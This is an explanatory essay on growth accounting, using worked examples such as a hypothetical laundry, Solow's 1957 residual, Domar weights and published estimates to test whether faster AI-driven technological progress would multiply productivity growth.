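# Faster Technological Progress and Productivity Growth: What Growth Accounting Implies for AI, and Where It Fails

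## The claim that faster technology means faster productivity growth

Productivity is the amount of goods and services that a firm, industry or country produces from a given amount of labour, machinery and other inputs. Over long periods, its growth matters more for living standards than almost anything else, because people can keep having more per hour of work only if each hour keeps producing more. Syverson (2026), a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, compares productivity growth to a speed limit. Economists trace where this growth comes from using growth accounting. They subtract from output growth the part that extra labour and capital (machines, buildings, software) can explain, and usually interpret the rest as technological progress.

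Reading the remainder as technological progress suggests that if AI makes technology progress faster, productivity growth should rise by the same factor. This inference is sound for some meanings of "technology" and badly wrong for others.

### One small firm

A hypothetical laundry that washes and irons shirts employs thirteen people, each working 2,000 hours a year. Its machines cost as much per year as seven more workers would, and soap and water are cheap enough to leave out. Its output in the first year is 520,000 shirts. The corresponding figure for a country is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything that people and firms produce, minus the materials they use up in production, adjusted for inflation.

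Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The laundry's 520,000 shirts took 26,000 hours, so its labour productivity is 20 shirts an hour. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The laundry's people and machines together cost as much as twenty workers, so its TFP is 26,000 shirts for each worker's worth of input.

In the second year the owner buys more machines, which cost as much per year as two more workers, and output rises by 10 per cent. Each hour of work now yields 22 shirts. But the laundry's inputs have also risen by 10 per cent, from 20 to 22, so TFP is unchanged. In the third year the owner buys nothing and hires nobody, but rearranges the shifts so that the machines no longer stand idle over lunch. Output rises by another 5 per cent, and so do output per hour and TFP.

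| | Staff | Machines (cost in workers) | Shirts | Shirts per hour | Shirts per unit of combined input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 13 | 7 | 520,000 | 20 | 26,000 |
| Year 2 | 13 | 9 | 572,000 | 22 | 26,000 |
| Year 3 | 13 | 9 | 600,600 | 23.1 | 27,300 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US figures, illustrates the same distinction with trench diggers in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*. One firm has ten people digging by hand, and another has two people with an excavator. Each digs a mile of trench a day. The second firm has five times the labour productivity, but its excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so the two firms' TFP is equal. A third firm also has two people and an excavator, but it digs a mile and a half a day. It may have better scheduling, more skilled drivers or a better manager.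 TFP captures the difference even though an outsider cannot easily tell which of these explains it.

In the laundry's third year, TFP rose by 5 per cent although nobody invented anything, so TFP growth does not necessarily measure technological progress.

An annual growth rate is the year's change as a percentage of the starting level. The laundry's TFP grew by 5 per cent in year three. Unless the owner finds another improvement, it will not grow in year four, even though the laundry still cleans the extra shirts. A lasting rise in the growth rate of productivity is far more powerful than a one-time gain in the level, because growth compounds. Syverson calculates that labour productivity growth of 2.2 per cent a year instead of 1.5 would leave GDP per head 7 per cent higher after a decade.

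Large differences are hard to picture. At 2 per cent a year, income doubles in 35 years; at 20 per cent it doubles in less than four. The economics columnist Tim Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, describes an economy growing at 20 per cent as one that doubles three times a decade, with children about 500 times richer than their parents. He is rounding up. Exact compounding gives 2.6 doublings a decade and a factor of about 240 over thirty years, which is hardly easier to imagine. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, converts the same rate into calendar time in a passage that AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes: ten years at 20 per cent amount to about 90 years of progress at 2 per cent. (AEI is the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.)

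### The claim, and three things it could mean

The claim under test is this: if AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, productivity will grow ten times as fast.

Some economists make milder versions of this claim. In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) argue that language models such as ChatGPT both make workers more productive and raise the rate of innovation. On his blog, the economist Jonathan Haskel (2025) quotes a numerical example of the effect on innovation. If productivity grows at 2 per cent a year, and the cognitive labour behind that growth becomes 20 per cent more productive, then productivity growth rises by 20 per cent, to 2.4 per cent a year, and stays there. By the same arithmetic, making that labour ten times as productive would raise productivity growth to 20 per cent a year.

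The arithmetic behind this claim is correct, but whether it applies depends on what is speeding up: the technology level of the whole economy, the efficiency of one technology, or the pace of research.

For the economy as a whole, the claim is true almost by definition. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, follows the economist Robert Solow and writes output as a multiplier, A, times a function of capital and labour. It labels A "current technology". If A doubles, the same people with the same machines produce twice as much. Nobody can observe A directly, so statisticians infer its growth from the growth of output and inputs, and call the result TFP growth. If A grows ten times faster, so does TFP, apart from measurement error.

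If technological progress is defined as TFP growth, the claim is true by definition but nearly empty. US TFP in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 1.0 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), so progress ten times as fast would mean TFP growth of about 10 per cent a year. The definition gives no reason to think that AI will bring this about, which is the difficult part to establish.

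RAND, the US research organisation, describes TFP as the usual best proxy for technological progress, but the Bureau also lists economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between uses as sources of TFP growth. TFP also differs from what most people mean by productivity, which is output per hour. Output per hour in the same US sector rose by 2.2 per cent in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8 points of that, additional capital per hour 0.9, and a more skilled and experienced workforce 0.4, with the remainder due to rounding. If TFP's contribution had been ten times as large and the others unchanged, output per hour would have grown by about 9.3 per cent, a little over four times the actual figure. Firms would presumably invest more as technology improved, which would raise the capital contribution too, but that takes time and needs a separate argument.

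Much of the excitement about AI concerns the efficiency of a single technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard was falling roughly threefold a year. They also report that the price of running a model at least as good as the one OpenAI sold in late 2022 had fallen from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) in under three years. If "technology" in the claim meant the efficiency of a single technology, US productivity growth would already be far faster than it is.

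A large improvement in a technology may raise productivity only slightly if the technology makes up a small share of costs. Suppose booking software makes up 1 per cent of a laundry's costs and becomes ten times cheaper. The laundry saves 0.9 per cent of its costs, and its total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about as much. Now suppose instead that ironing makes up a quarter of its costs, and a better press lets the staff iron 20 per cent more shirts for the same money. TFP rises by 4.3 per cent. Even free booking software would save only 1 per cent, unless the owner found many more uses for it.

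A technology's rate of improvement must be weighted before it can be used to estimate growth in the whole economy, and economists disagree far more about the weights than about the need for them. In his comparison of US industries, Syverson multiplies each sector's productivity growth by its share of total hours worked, so a small sector counts for less than a large one improving at the same speed. The need for weights also explains how someone can be very impressed by AI and still doubt its effect on GDP. For example, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely over the next ten to fifteen years.

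The claim can also refer to the pace of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates how quickly AI software would improve in a hypothetical world where AI systems do all AI research. Software quality here covers both how efficiently a system does a task and what tasks it can do at all. The first doubling of quality takes four and a half months. Because better software does better research, each later doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out possible shortages of computing power and data.

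Here "ten times faster" describes the improvement of AI software, which is one technology among many and still needs a weight. But the calculation first has to assume how much progress a given amount of research produces. Suppose the laundry's owner hires ten consultants instead of one to look for better ways of working. Several will come back with the same idea, and once they have found the easy improvements, the rest will be harder to find. Ten consultants will probably not produce ten times the improvement, and estimating the shortfall takes theory and evidence about how people find ideas. The passage with the 20 per cent and the 2.4 per cent assumes that progress rises one for one with research effort, permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse do allow for a shortfall, and on their assumptions research effort has to rise about 600-fold over a decade to make technology advance ten times as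 fast.

The following sections cover the three meanings, first the accounting for the whole economy, then the weights on particular technologies, and then research.

### Why the question is open

Serious opinion varies widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers will probably drive a century of technological development in less than a decade. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will add no more than 0.66 per cent to TFP in total over ten years. He thinks even this may be too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and his estimate falls below 0.53 per cent when he allows for harder ones.

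MacAskill and Moorhouse take 1.25 per cent a year as the normal growth of TFP. At that rate, Acemoglu's upper figure adds about six months of ordinary progress over ten years. A century of progress in a decade would add ninety years, because ten years of progress would have happened anyway.

Current statistics are not enough to choose between them. Syverson concludes from the US data in 2026 that there is convincing evidence of gains in particular workplaces, but that nobody can yet be certain of an effect on the whole economy. A small effect now would also not refute a forecast about AI systems that can replace researchers, because those systems did not yet exist when the forecast was made.

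The two forecasts contradict each other less directly than their numbers suggest. Acemoglu's estimate holds so long as AI works through savings on particular tasks, since he calculates the total from how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each. The laundry's cheaper software is a gain of that type. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate what happens when AI adds to the supply of research. Acemoglu's total could be right for what it covers and still leave out the most important effect. The 600-fold figure could also be right, but that much extra thinking might be of little use without laboratories, clinical trials and time.

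MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that slow experiments would hold back some fields, but reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could deliver a century's worth even if medicine stood still. This reply blurs different meanings of "technology". Their calculation measures progress by TFP, while their picture of the past century's progress includes quantum theory, penicillin and new theories of justice. A hundred years of progress in mathematics in ten would raise TFP by a century's worth only if the goods and services people pay for depended very heavily on mathematics, and how heavily they do is again a matter of weights.

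## Splitting output growth into capital, labour and the remainder

Growth accounting for a whole economy starts from a production function, an equation that gives total output for any quantities of inputs. The usual choice is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital and L is hours worked. A is the technology level, the multiplier on both inputs. The exponent α is a number between 0 and 1. If capital rises by 1 per cent, output rises by α per cent, and if labour rises by 1 per cent, output rises by 1−α per cent. Economists call these responses output elasticities. Because the two add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

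Two rules turn this into a statement about growth. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and raising a quantity to the power α multiplies its growth rate by α. Both rules come from taking logarithms and differentiating, and both are exact only for small changes. Together they give

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L

In the laundry's first year, machines made up 7 of its 20 units of cost, or 35 per cent. When the owner raised them from 7 to 9, capital grew by 28.6 per cent, and 0.35 × 28.6 is 10 per cent, which was the whole rise in output. A did not grow. (For a jump that large the rule is rough, and the production function itself would give 9.2 per cent. Statisticians keep the error small by working year by year and averaging the shares of neighbouring years.)

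Turned round, the formula gives the growth of A as what remains of output growth after subtracting the two input terms. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, gives official figures for the US private business sector that are enough to do the subtraction by hand, with capital's share at 0.35 and labour's at 0.65:

| Per cent a year | Output | Labour | Capital | Remainder, by hand | Published TFP |
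|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1973–1996 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1948–1996 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Output growth fell by 1.3 points after 1973. Slower capital growth explains only 0.1 of that, and labour grew faster than before, so the remainder must have fallen by 1.8 points. This calculation doesn't explain why the remainder fell, and almost three decades after the slowdown began, Hulten found that economists still had no agreed explanation for it.

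### Why income shares can stand in for the exponents

The calculation needs a value for α, which, like A, nobody can observe. Statisticians take it from income data, and the justification is an argument about how firms behave.

Suppose the laundry can rent another press for $10,000 a year. If the press would add $12,000 worth of ironing, the owner rents it. Each further press adds less, because the same thirteen people run them all, and the owner stops when the last one adds just $10,000. If the laundry is too small to affect the price of ironing, the rent of a press now equals the value of what one more press produces. Multiplying both by the number of presses and dividing by the laundry's sales turns the rent into capital's share of the laundry's income, and the value of what one more press produces into α, the percentage by which output rises when the laundry has 1 per cent more presses.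 Capital's share therefore equals α, and the same reasoning makes labour's share equal to 1−α.

Wages are easy to find in payroll data, but capital income is harder to measure because most firms own their machines and pay no rent for them. If returns to scale are constant, payments to labour and capital use up all revenue, so capital must earn whatever labour does not. Hulten points out that the method needs constant returns only for this step, and that a separate measure of the return on capital would make the assumption unnecessary. According to Crafts (2008), in *Solow and Growth Accounting*, economic historians normally expect a capital share between 0.3 and 0.4.

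The argument fails if firms have market power. Suppose they charge 10 per cent more than it costs them to produce one more unit. If labour's true elasticity is 0.65, wages come to 59 per cent of revenue (0.65 divided by 1.1), and a statistician who assigns the rest to capital gives it a weight of 41 per cent. Capital has grown faster than labour, so giving it too large a weight subtracts too much from output growth. On the 1948–1996 figures, this lowers the remainder from 1.2 to 1.1 per cent a year. Hulten sees no way to fix this within Solow's method, which can infer elasticities only from prices.

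It also fails if one firm's investment teaches its competitors something, because capital then adds more to output than its owners earn from it. If the true elasticity were 0.5, the same figures would leave a remainder of 0.85.

If returns to scale are increasing, part of the remainder is the benefit of producing on a larger scale. Hulten cites a 1981 study of the US electrical machinery industry by Prucha and Nadiri, who estimated the production function statistically instead of relying on income shares. They found that the remainder grew by 1.99 per cent a year between 1960 and 1980, and attributed 35 per cent of that growth to technical innovation, 42 per cent to economies of scale and 21 per cent to the costs of adjusting inputs.

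The production function above also keeps α constant however much capital firms accumulate, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily machines replace labour, is exactly one. If the elasticity is lower, returns to extra machines diminish faster, and a fixed α attributes too much of the growth to capital. Crafts recalculates US growth from 1835 to 1890 with an elasticity of 0.3 and technology that favoured the use of machines, assumptions that the historians Moses Abramovitz and Paul David thought right for that period. This raises estimated TFP growth from 0.24 to 0.9 per cent a year.

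Errors in the weights usually move the remainder by a few tenths of a percentage point, which is tolerable when the remainder is 2 per cent a year but serious when it is 0.3 per cent.

### What Solow did in 1957

Others had split growth in this way before Robert Solow. Crafts traces the idea to Jan Tinbergen in 1942, and researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research had already found that the remainder accounted for most of the rise in US labour productivity. Solow's "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function" added a derivation from the production function, which showed that the remainder measures shifts in the function itself. A rise in capital per hour moves the economy along the function, while a rise in A shifts the whole function up, so that the same inputs yield more.

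He used annual data on output per hour, capital per hour and capital's share of income in the US private non-farm economy from 1909 to 1949. Since machines stand idle in a depression, he reduced each year's capital stock by that year's unemployment rate. For each year, he multiplied the growth of capital per hour by capital's share and subtracted the result from the growth of output per hour. He then chained the remainders into an index of A.

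The technology index rose from 1 to 1.809 over the forty years, while output per hour, in constant prices, rose from 62.3 cents to $1.275. Dividing $1.275 by 1.809 gives 70.5 cents, which is what an hour of work would have produced with the machines of 1949 and the technology of 1909. By this calculation, additional capital accounts for about 8 cents of the 65-cent increase, or one eighth, and technical change accounts for the other seven eighths.

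Crafts reports that the same method would give much the same answer for those years with modern data. But in the long-run US figures he collects, the remainder accounts for at most half of labour productivity growth before 1890 and after 1966, even when it includes the effect of better education.

Economists quickly equated the remainder with technology. Abramovitz, who had published a similar finding a few months before Solow, recalled in *Search for the Sources of Growth* that Solow's paper encouraged them to do so. Abramovitz himself had called the remainder a "measure of our ignorance".

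Much of the work that followed tried to shrink the remainder. Edward Denison counted the education of the workforce as part of labour input, and the remainder fell to a little under half of labour productivity growth. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches went much further in 1967. They measured the services of each type of capital separately, corrected for education, and reduced estimated US TFP growth for 1945–65 from 1.6 per cent a year to 0.1. Denison replied that part of the difference came from their adjustment for how intensively firms used their machines, which they had inferred from electricity consumption. Hulten recounts that once Denison removed this adjustment and compared the same years, the remainder was again far from zero. They were all studying broadly the same economy but disagreed about how much to count as input, and any improvement counted as input is subtracted from TFP.

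In *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, Solow (2001) wrote that he had been uncomfortable using income shares as elasticities in 1957 and had become more so since, because doing so makes every result also depend on the hypothesis that the whole economy behaves in a very particular way.

### Why investment multiplies the effect

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that TFP in the US private business sector grew 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, with 35 per cent of income going to capital and 65 per cent to labour. At that rate, the same combination of labour and capital produced about 2.4 times as much at the end of the 73 years as at the start.

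Output per hour rose by more than that, because each hour of work also had more capital behind it. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the formula gives

growth of output per hour = growth of A + α × growth of capital per hour

Economists call the growth of capital per hour capital deepening. Some of it follows from better technology. When A rises by 1 per cent, output rises by 1 per cent, and so does the extra output from one more machine. Some machines that were not quite worth buying become worth buying, and people have more income from which to save. If firms respond by adding 1 per cent more capital, output rises by another 0.35 per cent. Firms can then add 0.35 per cent more capital, which raises output by another 0.12 per cent, and so on. The total rise in output is 1 + 0.35 + 0.12 + … = 1/0.65, or about 1.54 per cent.

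The same multiplier applies to growth that continues year after year. In the growth model that Solow published in 1956, people invest a constant fraction of output. If output grows faster than capital, investment becomes larger relative to the existing stock, and capital speeds up. If capital grows faster than output, it slows down. The economy settles where the two grow at the same rate. Call the growth rate of output per hour g. Capital per hour then also grows at g, the formula becomes g = growth of A + α × g, and so

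long-run growth of output per hour = growth of A ÷ (1−α)

With TFP growth of 1.2 per cent, this gives 1.8 per cent a year. US data roughly fit the condition behind this result. Between 1987 and 2025, output per hour in the private business sector grew by 2.1 per cent a year and capital per hour by 2.4 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

If TFP growth doubles to 2.4 per cent and stays there, labour productivity growth also doubles in the long run, to 3.7 per cent. At first it rises by only 1.2 points, because capital per hour is still growing at its old rate. The third row of the table assumes that firms and households keep investing the same fraction of output, that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year and that hours grow by 1 per cent a year.

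| Per cent a year | TFP | Capital per hour | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Just after | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Ten years on | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Long run | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

On these assumptions, capital growth takes about thirteen years to get halfway to its new rate, so only part of the effect of a technological acceleration would be visible after two or three years, even with perfect data.

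This also supplies the argument about investment that the claim of tenfold growth needed. The earlier calculation for 2025 held the contributions of capital and skills fixed. If capital has time to catch up, a tenfold rise in TFP growth also raises the part of labour productivity growth that depends on it tenfold. This condition is demanding, because TFP growth of 12 per cent a year would require capital per hour to grow by more than 18 per cent a year, compared with 2.4 per cent since 1987.

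The multiplier is also more sensitive to α than the remainder is. It is 1.43 with a capital share of 0.3 and 1.67 with a share of 0.4. It would be 2 if the learning between firms described above made the true elasticity 0.5.

### Progress that arrives inside new machines

So far A has been a multiplier on everything, including machines that firms bought years ago. A better way of arranging shifts can make those machines more productive, but firms can use some kinds of progress, which economists call embodied, only by buying new equipment. In his 2001 retrospective, Solow gave the example of jet engines, where better technology could not affect productivity unless airlines bought the aircraft.

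Soon after his 1957 paper, Solow thought it might have badly understated the role of investment for this reason, and he wrote a model in which all new technology has to arrive in new machines. Crafts reports that by 1963 Solow had estimated that technology embodied in capital improved by 5 per cent a year. With a capital elasticity of 0.36, technical change added 1.8 percentage points a year to US growth between 1929 and 1957. That was about 70 per cent of labour productivity growth, compared with seven eighths in the 1957 paper.

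For decades the data showed hardly any evidence of embodiment. Solow offers two reasons why it might not show up even if the idea were true. Embodiment works through the average age of equipment, which hardly changes when investment is steady. Firms can also sometimes fit new technology to old machines cheaply, which he had heard was common in chemical plants.

The idea revived when economists began to look at the prices of machines. Solow explains why with two imaginary economies. In the first, machines never change but take less and less labour to make. In the second, each machine takes the same labour to make but is better than the last. The two look the same in totals and price indexes, because in both the price of a given amount of machine power keeps falling. The rate of that fall therefore measures the progress, and for the postwar United States it was nearly 4 per cent a year. Solow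 adds that this progress does not raise output one for one. In the formula, 4 per cent more machine power a year adds only 0.35 × 4, or 1.4 percentage points, to output growth, even if the figure applies to all capital.

Computers are the clearest case. Suppose a firm replaces a $1,000 laptop with one that costs the same and is twice as fast. A statistician who adjusts for quality records that the firm now has twice as much computer capital. In the firm's accounts K has risen and A has not, although the firm spent no more than before and only the technology changed.

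The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the services US private nonfarm businesses got from computers and related equipment grew by 14.3 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, compared with 1.5 per cent for buildings and other structures. Computer services therefore rose about 140-fold, and much of that rise must reflect better machines, since firms did not install 140 times as many. The Bureau attributes 0.3 percentage points a year of labour productivity growth over the period to information-processing equipment, and counts this as a contribution from capital.

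Progress in computers still counts as TFP growth for the firms that make them, because their output of computing power rises much faster than their inputs. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, TFP in the US computer and electronics industry grew by 12.8 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017. If a country makes its own computers, its growth accounts therefore include the improvement both as TFP in the industry that builds them and as capital in the industries that use them. If it imports them all, the accounts include only the capital.

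This makes TFP a poor guide to the pace of general technological progress. Moura (2020), in *Total factor productivity and the measurement of neutral technology*, argues that published TFP series, including the Bureau's, mix general improvements with sector-specific ones, and that they shouldn't be used to track general technology when machines are improving faster than other goods.

### Where growth shows up, and what caused it

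In the long-run case above, TFP grows by 1.2 per cent and labour productivity by 1.8. A growth accountant would credit 1.2 points to TFP and the other 0.6, a third of the total, to capital. But in Solow's growth model, if A had not grown, capital per hour and output per hour would eventually have stopped growing too. Better technology therefore caused all of the growth, a third of it through investment.

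Growth accounting takes the growth of capital as given, without explaining why firms invested. When a technology leads to investment, growth accounting therefore understates how much slower growth would have been without that technology.

One remedy is to count capital as a separate source of growth only when it grows faster than output. Rearranging the per-hour formula gives

growth of output per hour = growth of A ÷ (1−α) + α ÷ (1−α) × growth of capital per unit of output

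Labour productivity in the US private business sector grew 2.1 per cent a year between 1987 and 2025, and the Bureau's conventional accounts attribute 0.9 points of that to capital. Capital per unit of output grew only about 0.3 per cent a year, so capital's own contribution is about 0.2 points under the alternative formula.

Hulten made a correction of this type for US output growth between 1948 and 1966. The conventional remainder accounted for 34 per cent of growth, but technical change accounted for 64 per cent once the investment it had induced was included. For Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan from 1966 to the early 1990s, the correction raised the share from about a third to nearly half. Several economists had concluded from conventional accounts that East Asia was growing mainly by adding capital and workers, and Paul Krugman had argued that such growth must slow. The correction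 weakens that argument but does not refute it, since about half of the growth still came from other sources.

The alternative formula also assumes that technology causes any capital growth that merely keeps pace with output. But when progress is embodied in new equipment, investment also partly determines how fast A can grow. An airline industry that stopped buying aircraft, for example, would stop getting better engines.

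Research and development contributes to growth through both capital and TFP, so the split between them is a poor guide to what caused the growth. Statisticians treat a firm's spending on research and development as investment, so the knowledge it produces for that firm counts as capital. They also estimate how much the same research helps other firms, and that benefit stays in TFP. The Bureau estimated that research and development added 0.3 percentage points to private nonfarm labour productivity growth in 2024 through capital, and another 0.3 points through TFP.

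## From one improving technology to the whole economy

A fast-improving industry such as computers adds to the economy's productivity growth only in proportion to its size. The industry's share of GDP, the obvious measure of size, is often too small a weight.

### Why the weights add up to more than one

A hypothetical country has only power stations and laundries. Each year, the power stations sell $40 million of electricity, all to the laundries, and spend the money on staff and machines. The laundries spend $40 million on electricity and $60 million on staff and machines, and sell $100 million of clean shirts to households. GDP is $100 million, the value of the shirts alone, because the laundries use up the electricity in production.

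Suppose the power stations become 1 per cent more productive, so they can generate the same electricity with 1 per cent less staff and machinery. That frees $0.4 million of inputs, or 0.4 per cent of GDP. If the laundries become 1 per cent more productive, they can clean the same shirts with 1 per cent less of everything they buy, including electricity. That frees $1 million, or 1 per cent of GDP. If both improve, the country gains 1.4 per cent of GDP, although each industry improved by only 1 per cent.

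In each case the gain is the industry's improvement times its sales, divided by GDP. Economists call the ratio of sales to GDP a Domar weight, after Evsey Domar, who proposed it in 1961. The weights here are 0.4 and 1. They add up to 1.4 because the electricity counts twice, once in the power stations' sales and again in the price of a shirt. This is correct because the electricity passes through two processes and both have improved. Using the industries' shares of GDP, 0.4 and 0.6, as weights would give a gain of only 1 per cent.

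Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that the same rule holds for any number of industries, however they buy from one another:

growth of aggregate TFP = sum over all industries of (sales ÷ GDP) × growth of the industry's TFP

Sales figures are enough to apply the theorem. Economists don't need to know how easily customers switch between products, because in an efficient economy the last worker hired adds the same value in every industry. When electricity gets slightly cheaper, some workers will move, but moving a few people between equally valuable jobs barely changes total output, so almost all of the gain is the direct saving.

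That reasoning also shows where the theorem fails. It holds only for small changes, because a large improvement alters how much people spend on a product, and therefore its weight. It also requires an efficient economy. Suppose a laundry without competitors charges far more than it costs to clean a shirt. Customers then value an extra clean shirt above the labour it takes, so an improvement that draws workers into the laundry brings a further gain that sales figures miss. The theorem also covers only what the accounts record. Someone who uses AI to plan the family's meals saves time, but there is no sale, so the activity has a weight of zero. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) leaves such household uses out of its model and notes that they lie largely outside GDP.

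### From industries to tasks

An accountant, a nurse and a laundry manager may all use AI to write letters, so economists apply the theorem to tasks rather than industries. Haskel explains that if AI raises only the productivity of labour, an industry's TFP rises by that gain times labour's share of its sales. Multiplying this by the industry's Domar weight cancels the sales, leaving the productivity gain weighted by the pay for the affected work divided by GDP.

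His example comes from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60 per cent of GDP, which gives a gain of 18 per cent. The 60 per cent weight looks too high, because all US labour earns only about that share of income, which would leave nothing for drivers, cooks and builders. Korinek and colleagues count 62.4 per cent of US workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). That share of labour's 60 per cent is about 37 per cent of GDP, or somewhat more if cognitive workers earn above-average pay, so the gain would be about 11 per cent.

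Even 11 per cent assumes that AI helps with all cognitive work. Acemoglu uses a formula with four factors, which drops that assumption:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth doing with AI × saving on labour costs × labour's share of the tasks' costs

A task is "exposed" if AI could substantially cut the time it takes. The second factor is included because using AI for an exposed task isn't always worthwhile. A laundry that gets three phone calls a day could have AI answer them, but setting it up would cost more than it saved. The last factor is included because AI saves workers' time but not office space or equipment.

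Acemoglu estimates that $200 of every $1,000 of GDP comes from tasks exposed to AI. Of that, 23 per cent, or $46, comes from tasks worth doing with AI. Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the $46, or $24.60, and AI saves 27 per cent of that labour cost, or $6.64. TFP therefore rises by 0.66 per cent over ten years.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula, with $600 of every $1,000 in exposed tasks and AI worth using for half of that. Labour accounts for 57 per cent of that $300, or $171. Saving 40 per cent of the $171 gives $68.40, or 6.8 per cent over ten years.

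Korinek and colleagues, in a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, work out three scenarios for 2030, measured from 2024. These are not forecasts, and the paper gives them no probabilities. Their second factor is the share of occasions on which people use AI for a task it can help with, which may be well below the share on which using it would be worthwhile. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs alongside the others and calculates the scenarios' annual rates.

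| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.72% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
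| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.25 |

The scenarios measure the saving in logarithms, so 0.30 means that the cost of the task falls by 26 per cent, 0.45 means 36 per cent and 0.80 means 55 per cent. The modest scenario therefore has nearly the same saving and total as Acemoglu's estimate, but reaches that total in six years instead of ten. The products in the table are approximations for small changes. When Korinek and colleagues solve their model exactly, the gains are 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent, so the approximation is good until the changes become very large.

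Other estimates lie between the extremes. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), by OECD economists, extends Acemoglu's method with a model of how industries buy from one another and estimates that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that generative AI will make TFP 1.5 per cent higher by 2035.

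These are all one-time gains in the level of TFP, like the gain from rearranging the laundry's shifts. In Penn Wharton's projection, AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and by 2075 the level of TFP is only 3.7 per cent higher than it would have been without AI.

Investment adds to the GDP gain from higher productivity. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. If capital catches up with better technology, the multiplier of 1.54 would turn his 0.66 per cent productivity gain into a GDP gain of 1.0 per cent, just below that range.

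### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Aghion and Bunel's total is 10.3 times Acemoglu's. Their exposed share is 3 times his, their share worth doing with AI is 2.2 times his, their saving is 1.5 times his and their labour share is 1.07 times his. If their numbers are put into his formula one at a time, his 0.66 per cent rises to 2.0 with their exposed share, 1.4 with their share worth doing with AI, 1.0 with their saving and 0.71 with their labour share. Acemoglu's April 2024 draft also gave 0.71 per cent, so the final version seems to differ from it only in the labour share.

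Most of the dispute is therefore about how much of the economy AI can help with. Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated in 2023 whether language models could significantly reduce the time tasks take. Aghion and Bunel cite another study of tasks, by Gmyrek and colleagues, that found 18.5 per cent in advanced countries. But Aghion and Bunel prefer a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, based on the abilities jobs require, that found 60 per cent in the United States and 68 per cent in the United Kingdom. These are shares of tasks, but the formula needs a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar, which would be wrong if the exposed tasks were concentrated in a few industries.

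Their 60 per cent is also close to the 62.4 per cent of US workers in cognitive occupations, which is the most that AI could ever affect in Korinek and colleagues' model. A ten-year forecast that uses 60 per cent in effect assumes that AI will soon be useful for nearly all cognitive work. The scenarios' 20, 30 and 50 per cent come from the low end, the middle and near the high end of the Eloundou ratings, so even the study behind Acemoglu's figure gives a wide range.

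The share of tasks worth doing with AI has the weakest evidence. The 23 per cent figure comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how many of the tasks computer vision could do would be worth automating at current costs. Aghion and Bunel point out that keeping this figure for ten years assumes costs don't fall, and that image recognition may be a poor guide to generative AI. Svanberg's team also calculated how the share grows as costs fall. Using those calculations, Aghion and Bunel estimate that it would reach about 50 per cent after ten years if costs fell 22 per cent a year, roughly the rate one study found for computing. If costs fell 50 per cent a year, it would reach about 80 per cent.

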